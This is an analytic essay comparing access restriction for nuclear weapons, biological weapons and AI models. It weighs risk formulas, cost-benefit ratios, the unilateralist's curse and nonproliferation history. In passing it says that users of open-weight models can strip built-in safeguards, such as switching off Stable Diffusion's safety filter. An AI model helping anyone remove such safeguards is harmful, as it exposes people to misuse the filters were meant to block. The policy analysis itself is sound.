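# Restricting access to dangerous capabilities: nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI

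## The argument for few holders, and the questions that test it

Access restriction is any measure that limits who can obtain or use a capability by controlling materials, knowledge, equipment or services. Governments have restricted access to nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and most of them have renounced biological weapons by treaty since the 1970s. Around 2020, AI companies began to control who could use their strongest models, and the US government also intervened in 2026. The policy is usually called nonproliferation, a term taken from the nuclear case that means keeping the number of holders from growing. A holder is a state, firm, group or person able to use the weapon or capability.

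The reasoning that connects the three cases fits into five lines:

1. Some capabilities can do very great harm.
2. Some possible holders would misuse them or have accidents with them.
3. Each added holder adds a chance of harm.
4. Governments and firms can limit access at a bearable cost.
5. So they should limit access.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's opening claim for nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. The claim needs more care for AI, because a model often does harm by helping a person who already wants to do it. The harm then depends on uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with what was already available. A model that recites a microbiology textbook gives little uplift, even if the output sounds alarming, while one that gets a novice past the steps where novices usually fail may give a great deal.

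Some holders would misuse what they had. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They killed 13 people and injured about 5,800 in an attempt to bring about the end of the world. Even a well-meaning research team might publish a biology model to speed up medicine and so make it available to the next such cult. If many teams hold the same dangerous capability, the least cautious one can release it even if all the others would not.

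Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. The argument for few holders requires only that the chance increases with that number. The exact chance depends on how likely each holder is to cause harm and whether holders act independently.

The five lines treat the existing holders as a fixed background risk, but a holder may behave differently when nobody else has the same capability. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* distinguishes "bottom-up misuse", in which a member of the public uses AI to cause harm, from "top-down misuse", in which officials or elites use it to watch or censor people or to entrench themselves. Wider access makes bottom-up misuse more likely, and tighter control makes top-down misuse more likely. So the conclusion follows only with an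 extra premise, that restricting access does not make the remaining holders so much more dangerous that it cancels the benefit of having fewer of them.

### What a bearable cost would be

Most of the downsides of restricting access arise because these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. Keeping a drug-discovery model from poisoners also keeps it from some chemists. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) lists other downsides of overly tight access: outside researchers study the models later, useful applications go unbuilt, and a narrower group of people makes decisions about the technology.

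Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh this. They multiply two ratios. The "value ratio" compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The "targetedness ratio" compares how hard a restriction hits misuse with how hard it hits legitimate use. (One sentence in the paper has the second fraction upside down, but their equation and their later use of the term both require this reading.) Spelled out, the product is:

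(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on misuses caught ÷ effect on uses caught)

If the product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio is above 1, the harm a restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys. In an invented example, there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, and the restriction completely blocks whatever it catches. The value ratio is then 0.1. A screen that catches 90% of misuses and wrongly catches 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 30, so the product is 3 and the screen is worth having. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI classifier that flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A screen with those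 rates would not be worth having in this example, because the product would be about 0.29.

If each misuse instead does a million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the product for the same poor screen rises to nearly 300. This is roughly why people accept crude restrictions on anything resembling a nuclear weapon but object to them on image generators. The calculation has an obvious flaw, however, because it leaves out what the people running the screen might do.

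### How few is "few"

Having "few holders" means quite different things for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. So a small number of holders can still have a very large number of weapons.

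The permitted number of holders of biological weapons is zero. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them. According to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 189 states have joined. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The ban on agents and toxins depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous organism if the type and quantity are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. The legal limit is a poor guide to how many could make such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they believe that some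 states still run weapons programmes.

In AI, "few" means a handful of firms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks models by a composite index of ability as of 1 September 2026, and the top four are closed, meaning their developers do not release them for download. Use is also concentrated. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for a developer of downloadable models and so has an interest in the point, says three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through the services of companies with closed models. No treaty limits AI to these firms. Their number is small mainly because of expense and scarce skill, and both can change. The next four models in Mozilla's ranking are free to download, and Mozilla puts the average lag behind the closed ones at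 around four months. The frontier, meaning whatever the best current systems can do, may stay in few hands while any fixed capability, such as helping a novice with a given attack, spreads beyond them quickly.

### Materials, knowledge and finished systems

A government or firm that wants to limit access can restrict the materials, the knowledge or the finished system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes nuclear nonproliferation as enormously costly, and as somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chemical weapons controls also rely on restricting materials. Anderljung and Hazell note that much of the export regime covers the chemicals and their precursors but not information about toxicity.

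Knowledge is hard to restrict. Physicists published work on the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, before the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime bomb programme, began. How much secrecy helps depends on whether a would-be weapon-maker mainly lacks knowledge or equipment. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay, argues that someone with free expert advice on nuclear weapons would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry, whereas a biological weapon needs comparatively cheap facilities and a lot of skill. If that's right, an AI system that supplies skill lowers the barrier to biological weapons much more than the barrier to nuclear ones.

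The finished system is the warhead, the stockpiled agent or, for AI, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike a warhead, weights can be copied at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them afterwards. The materials of AI are mainly specialised chips, and the knowledge is the methods developers use to train a model.

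Models reach users in two main ways. In one, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and sells a service. Users type requests into a web page, or programs send them through an interface called an API, and the company's machines run the model and return the answers. Since every request passes through the company, it can check who is asking, refuse some requests, keep records and close accounts. *Structured access* (2022) named this kind of controlled interaction. A standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 to approved users through its own platform. In the stricter form, vetted access, only approved users can reach a model or some of its functions. The company can also withdraw a service suddenly. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block non-Americans from its two most powerful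 models, and the company, faced with the complexity of screening users, took them offline for everyone.

The alternative is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer then can't inspect requests, close accounts or recall copies. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort. A company with poor computer security risks much the same result, because it can't control how thieves use or share stolen weights.

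### Why persuasive AI is the hard case

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does. Manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. The five-line argument applies much less well to an AI system that can do either on a large scale than it does to a bomb or a virus.

Persuasion works through speech, so a persuasive message is already the finished product. A would-be bioterrorist with perfect instructions still needs a laboratory, which gives the authorities a second chance to stop him. The closest equivalent for persuasion is the means of delivery. Anderljung and Hazell observe that an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, and platforms could make those scarcer by checking identity documents or charging a small fee. That would slow a troll farm, but it wouldn't affect a chatbot that persuades its own users in conversation.

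Legitimate uses are also common. Advertisers, teachers, doctors, charities and candidates for office all try to persuade people, and the text they need often looks like the text a manipulator needs. Anderljung and Hazell make this point about spear phishing, which means tricking a chosen victim with a tailored message. A model's owner can hardly tell such a message from a marketing email, because the difference lies in what the sender intends. In terms of their ratios, targetedness is low and the value of ordinary use is high, so only very great harm from misuse would justify a restriction.

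Finally, it is unclear whether persuasive AI is safer in many hands or in few. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that in many hands it would produce a flood of personalised disinformation, and that in few hands it would let governments control what people hear. They think the flood could also leave a few voices in charge, because people swamped with falsehoods may retreat to a small number of trusted sources. This was a forecast from 2023, and they gave no measurements of how persuasive the systems were, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A firm or government with the only strongly persuasive AI might be able to use it secretly on voters, which a state with the only nuclear weapons could not do with those. The usual remedy, someone else arguing back, would be weaker because nobody else would have a comparable tool.

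### Who carries the reasoning over to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for few holders most directly. They want providers to offer the most dangerous capabilities only through controlled services with identity checks, and to guard the information needed to develop them as states guard nuclear secrets. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further in 2025 and made nonproliferation to rogue actors one part of a national strategy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes that strategy alongside Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan for participating states to withhold essential inputs from the rest. Anderljung and Hazell support restricting capabilities case by case, where harm is large, later remedies are weak and a targeted measure exists. Anthropic's chief executive rejects a ban on open-weight models but favours chip controls and mandatory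 safety testing, according to the Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. The editorial points out that these measures suit firms that already own the computing power.

Among the critics, the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, favours using the delay before a capability spreads to build defences, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons inflates expectations and draws attention away from sector-specific rules. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and they urge adaptation as a complement to restriction. The technology companies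 behind a July 2026 open letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), defend open weights as a way to keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands, though they concede that the risks are real. OpenAI's position is a little unclear, because IT-Online reports that it is lobbying for more restrictions, while the Hindustan Times names it as a signatory.

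Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, accepts most of the differences that critics list but still finds the comparison useful, partly because learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson. Appeals to fairness don't settle the dispute. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) considers a follower of John Rawls, the philosopher who judged institutions by how they treat the worst-off. Such a person might want many people to be able to build AI, or might equally want trusted parties to control it and governments to spread the benefits through taxation and a basic income.

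### The questions, in order

Someone deciding whether to restrict a capability needs to answer five questions. Their order matters because a bad enough answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. How does the risk change as the number of holders grows? If one more holder adds almost nothing, there is little for a restriction to achieve.
2. What can anyone actually restrict? The answer may be a metal, a sample, a chip, a file or a service, and for some capabilities it may be nothing at all.
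3. How long will the restriction last, and what will people do with the delay? Two years in which nobody builds a defence may only postpone the harm.
4. Who gets access, and who decides? A rule that shuts out vaccine researchers, or that a government can rewrite in an afternoon, has costs that don't show up in a count of holders.
5. What might the few do with what they hold? For nuclear weapons this is a question about war. For persuasive AI it is also about elections, markets and what people come to believe, and there the danger from the few could be as large as the one that the restriction was meant to remove.

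## Estimating how risk changes with the number of holders

The simplest estimate needs two numbers: how many holders there are (n), and the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year (p). One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, so that what one does has no bearing on what the others do, the chance that all of them get through is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is the remainder:

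1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 0.9% with nine holders, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. Nobody has measured p for nuclear weapons, pathogens or AI models, and 0.1% is just a round number used for illustration. The chance with a thousand holders is below 100% because in some years two or three of them would cause a catastrophe and in other years none would.

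Over y years the exponent becomes n × y. At 0.1% each, nine holders have an even chance of lasting 77 years without a catastrophe, and a thousand have an even chance of lasting a little over eight months. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies a two-parameter model of this sort to the survival of whole civilisations, on the grounds that biotechnology may give thousands or millions of people a power that only a few have had. (The paper also uses the model to ask how many civilisations elsewhere might still be around to send signals.)

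### When the risk is proportional to the number of holders

If pandemic risk is proportional to the number of capable people, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim, AI assistants that increase that number 100-fold also increase the risk 100-fold. This holds only while the number of capable people times each person's probability of causing a pandemic is small, and the newly capable people resemble the existing ones.

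While n × p is small, the formula gives almost exactly n × p, which is a proportional relationship. After that the two come apart, as they do here with p still at 0.1%:

| Holders | n × p | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,000% | over 99.99% |

Cutting the number of holders from 100 to 50 roughly halves the chance, from 9.5% to 4.9%. Cutting it from 10,000 to 5,000 only lowers the chance from nearly 100% to 99.3%. A restriction that would work well early on can therefore be nearly useless once a capability has spread.

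Published estimates of pandemic risk are well within the range where risk is nearly proportional to the number of holders. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, and the formula would still be nearly proportional at ten times that figure.

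The weaker part of the claim is that new holders will behave like the old ones. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. In one scenario, AI systems can coach many more science graduates through engineering a virus, and no new safeguards are in place. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

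The difference comes from intent. Righetti estimates that in a given year about 0.3 in a million capable biology PhDs would try, against 0.03 in a million science graduates and 0.01 in a million other people. Most of the newcomers belong to the less willing groups, so the average willingness falls. Righetti partly offsets this by doubling the rate for everyone except the PhDs, on the assumption that easier success would tempt more people. Without that assumption the risk would have risen less.

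The effects of ability and intent also multiply. In Righetti's model, if about 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work but no more of them wanted to attack, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million capable graduates tried but ability did not change, the figure would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. So someone judging an AI system needs to know whether it makes an attack more tempting as well as easier, and laboratory tests measure only whether it makes one easier.

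All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to nearly 13% after it, so the two ranges overlap. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts went from 0.3% to 1.5% when told to assume certain AI capabilities. These estimates are not independent, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, and the institute had recommended the five forecasters because of their answers to its own survey. A several-fold rise seems plausible, but the exact multiple is too uncertain to rely on.

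### Removing the likely misusers

If some holders are much more likely than others to cause a catastrophe, the total number of holders is a poor target for policy. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people hold some capability. For 990 of them, the yearly chance of each causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and for the other ten it is 1 in 20.

| What the authorities do | Holders left | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
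|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 46% |
| Remove 500 of the safer holders | 500 | 43% |
| Remove 500 at random, including five of the dangerous ten | 500 | 26% |
| Remove only the dangerous ten | 990 | 9% |

Removing the 1% of holders most likely to act reduces risk far more than removing half of all holders at random. In the extreme case, one holder is certain to act (p = 1), and removing any number of the others does not change the risk.

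The authorities have to identify the dangerous holders, but they don't have to find all ten. Removing eight of them lowers the chance to 18%, which is still better than halving the total at random. If the authorities can't tell the dangerous holders from the rest at all, they can lower the risk only by making a deep cut in the total number of holders.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater biological risk comes from many people with few resources or from a few powerful actors such as governments. They treat an attack as a chain of independent steps, and an actor with more resources is more likely to complete each one. In their model, the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

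Suppose, for example, that 100,000 weak actors and ten powerful ones all try, and that each weak actor has a 10% chance of passing any given step while each powerful one has a 90% chance. With five steps, about one weak actor and six powerful ones succeed on average. With four steps, about ten weak actors and between six and seven powerful ones succeed. With three, about 100 weak actors and seven powerful ones do. Weak actors most need an AI system's help, so a system that removes steps changes who is dangerous as well as how many are. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit on success. That is an argument for guarding the hardest step closely rather than making every step slightly harder.

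Much recent work on AI, including Righetti's model, focuses on lone attackers. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article in which Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warn that this focus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. Their warning seems at least partly right, because a rule that keeps the public from using a biology model does not stop a government with its own scientists.

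### The unilateralist's curse

The same pattern can appear even when every holder means well. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to introduce the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the one with the most favourable view of it decides for all of them. They don't judge whether the magazine was right to publish, but they are more critical of Thomas Austin, the grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so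 and hadn't.

In their model, an act has a true value to the world, V, which nobody knows. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. For a harmful act V is negative, so an actor goes ahead wrongly only when the error is positive and larger than the harm. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, one actor goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N actors does so with probability:

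1 − F(−V)^N

The earlier formula also applies here, with p now standing for the probability of an honest mistake. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

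The result depends heavily on how bad the act is. If V is −2, a group of five actors makes the mistake 11% of the time and a group of twenty makes it 37% of the time. So the problem is worst for acts that are moderately harmful and seem debatable, such as publishing a worrying experiment or releasing a model whose dangers experts dispute.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. Bostrom and colleagues contrast the model with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that, under the right conditions, a group's average judgement improves as the group grows. However, the highest judgement of an action's value becomes less accurate in a larger group, and that judgement determines whether the action happens when any one actor can go ahead alone.

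#### What the actors could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position follow a "principle of conformity" and become less willing to act alone. They describe several ways to follow the principle.

The actors can try pooling their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. Even if they share everything, they may still disagree.

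Each actor can instead allow for the chance that it has overestimated the act's value. The technique comes from auctions, where the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated most, and sensible bidders allow for this. An actor should estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there is one other actor, or 1 when there are three others. For the act worth −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that any of four actors goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. Bostrom and colleagues admit that real people will rarely manage the calculation.

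The actors can instead follow a law, an institution's decision or a vote, even if they privately disagree. American microbiologists did roughly this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from different organisms) until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the next year.

In the model, if five actors hold a majority vote on the act worth −1 and all respect the result, the act goes ahead about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each decides alone. Cutting the number of independent actors from twenty to five only lowers the chance from 97% to 58%. Among well-meaning holders, then, a binding joint decision protects people much better than having fewer holders who each decide alone. A vote doesn't protect against a holder who means harm or ignores the result.

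#### Whether deferring does more harm than good

A group can also be wrong when it says no. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own argument, and concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as more important than the mathematics.

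Their replies are only partly convincing. They suggest that people remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, which may be true but is hard to check. They say a vote could include outsiders, who might have backed Ellsberg, but it is difficult to see how outsiders could vote on papers they weren't allowed to read. Their better reply is that past societies were often much too deferential for other reasons, so some rashness may have been useful then without being useful now.

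The decision rule also matters. If an act is worth +1 and all five actors must agree before anyone proceeds, they will block it 58% of the time, which is also how often at least one of five independent actors would carry out an act worth −1. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council veto as a real case of one member spoiling a decision. Letting any one of several gatekeepers refuse access to a model will tend to produce too many refusals, for the same statistical reason that independent developers tend to release too often.

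*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another forum post, objects more narrowly that people talk as if the curse afflicted any group of independent actors, when those who know about it and allow for it suffer much less. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions already deal with many cases. For example, a chemist with a promising but possibly toxic molecule should usually pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch toxicity. Markets similarly depend on founders who try things most people think will fail.

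Armstrong would worry about the curse in areas with weak regulation, new technology or a small chance of enormous harm, and he put future AI in all three. These criteria seem sensible. Ellsberg's critics could argue with him afterwards and courts could review what he did, but nobody can take back a pathogen's genetic sequence or a set of model weights after strangers have copied it.

### Harms that the formula fits, and harms it doesn't

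The formula assumes that each holder's p does not change when others gain or lose access. This is reasonable where one user can do the damage alone. A cult that wants to release a virus is not much deterred by the existence of other cults. The same is true of someone who wants to publish a weapon design or use AI to cheat a pensioner out of her savings.

Nuclear-armed states are different because they deter and provoke each other. A state's chance of using its weapons depends on who else has them and what those others seem about to do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on most submarines that would have been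 enough. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. No single value of p for the Soviet Union could describe this risk, because it came from an encounter between two holders.

Nine holders of nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more. If wars begin between pairs, the risk could grow faster than the number of holders. But if fear of retaliation prevents war, a new holder might make war less likely. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether it would. Counting pairs can't settle the question, because it assumes that each new pair adds risk.

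With persuasive AI, holders may also compete for the same audience, and the harm then depends on how much influence each has compared with the rest. The formula would give one holder the lowest risk of any number above zero, which seems wrong for a democracy, where a single persuader without rivals could have too much influence.

### How such estimates mislead

Even where one user is enough, holders' failures are often linked. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of an accident in a year, all of it from one flaw in a safety cabinet they all bought. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then 0.1%, not the 63% that the formula gives for independent failures, but if the flaw causes one accident, it causes all 1,000. The average number of accidents per year is the same in both cases, so the formula overstates how often a year has any accidents and understates how many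 happen in such a year.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If p seems equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, its average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe with 1,000 holders is 43% rather than 63%. People usually put a single average into the formula, which gives the higher figure.

Links can also change the number of holders, n. If nine firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing their model weights to a thief who publishes them, there is about a 9% chance each year that at least one firm's weights are published and anyone who downloads them becomes a holder. A forecast that keeps n at nine leaves out what may be the most likely route to disaster.

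Counting only institutions leaves out how many people in each one could misuse the capability. If a laboratory has 1,000 cleared staff and a yearly risk of 0.1%, the average risk per person is about one in a million, and the laboratory's risk grows as it hires. Restricting a capability to trained specialists doesn't remove this problem, because they have the highest rate of trying in Righetti's estimates. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that participants in a Swiss project on the misuse of biology knew of only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. One case isn't enough to establish a rate, but it is a reason to doubt that credentials are a reliable safeguard.

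Finally, the few who keep access may become more dangerous because others have lost it. When n × p is small, cutting the number of holders from 20 to 10 halves the risk, but the gain disappears if having fewer rivals doubles the chance that each remaining holder causes a catastrophe. The gain from cutting 1,000 holders to nine is much harder to erase, because each of the nine would have to become about a hundred times as dangerous. This calculation counts only the kind of catastrophe that the excluded holders might have caused, so it can leave out great harm from top-down misuse.

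## Nuclear weapons: what kept the number of holders low

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Less than 1% of mined uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant has to raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to roughly 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

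From the start, the hard part of making nuclear weapons was building the plants to produce highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The United States spent more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget on producing these two materials and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In the 1960s another weapons laboratory, Livermore, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources alone. They had a credible design within about three years, but no enriched uranium or plutonium to build it with.

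Fissile material (weapon-usable uranium and plutonium) is therefore an unusually good control point, meaning an input that every user needs, few can supply and others can track. It has become somewhat harder to track because enrichment plants can now be much smaller. The wartime American plants were among the largest buildings in the world, but a modern gas centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain. Iran built one at Fordow, though Western governments found it and exposed it in 2009, about two years before it started up.

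### The treaty and the machinery around it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on to others. Every other member promises not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. All members also promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that this last promise has no timetable. The treaty has 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any member can leave on three months' notice, and North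 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons, using a method similar to bank auditing. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators record what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors take their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies in the records. They have no power to stop a state from diverting material to weapons, but they hope to detect it early enough for governments to respond.

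Measurement error limits this method at big plants. If a plant handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, a loss of 50 kg (enough for several bombs) could be mistaken for ordinary error. Inspectors also looked mainly at what states had declared, which was a worse gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but it binds only the 140 or so states that have accepted it. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that "a careful cheater is likely to succeed given enough patience."

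India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting governments responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set wider, voluntary guidelines. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule, although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

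The remaining tools are protection and punishment. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

### The forecasts that failed

In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1950 at the earliest, and most likely by mid-1953. It tested one in August 1949. Forecasters later overestimated how many other states would be determined to build one.

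In the Brookings Institution paper *Predicting Proliferation*, Moeed Yusuf reviewed forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, Kennedy was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

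Four of the eight countries on the study's shortlist eventually built a bomb, so the list was fairly accurate. McNamara also expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five and many more countries to follow, but only Pakistan and North Korea did.

Most forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that they would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build one once it had the physical ability. The CIA's analysts at one point expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's test they listed ten candidates.

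The failure of Kennedy's forecast does not show that the danger was imaginary. He gave his warning while he was trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and governments then spent years trying to prevent what he had predicted. If those efforts worked, the result would look the same as if the forecast had been wrong from the beginning.

### Why so few states built the bomb

Technical difficulty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, counts about two dozen countries that keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium but no nuclear weapons, while Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor. Difficulty did hold back badly run programmes, however. Iraq and Libya had oil money and tried for years, but neither had a bomb when outsiders ended the attempt.

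Alliances mattered in some cases. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that the United States would keep defending it, and dropped the plan after Washington threatened the whole relationship. But Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO, and Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to any alliance.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of sanctions deters states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs. In his account, sanctions are therefore imposed on the few states willing to bear them, and this selection effect makes sanctions look ineffective if one considers only those states.

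Robichaud argues that the most important reason was choice, because the great majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. Some were horrified by the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean joined a treaty that makes the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, agreed to inspect each other. However, lack of demand is hard to separate from the other explanations, because security guarantees make a bomb less useful and sanctions make pursuing one less attractive. States that never tried to build a bomb also left little evidence of their reasons.

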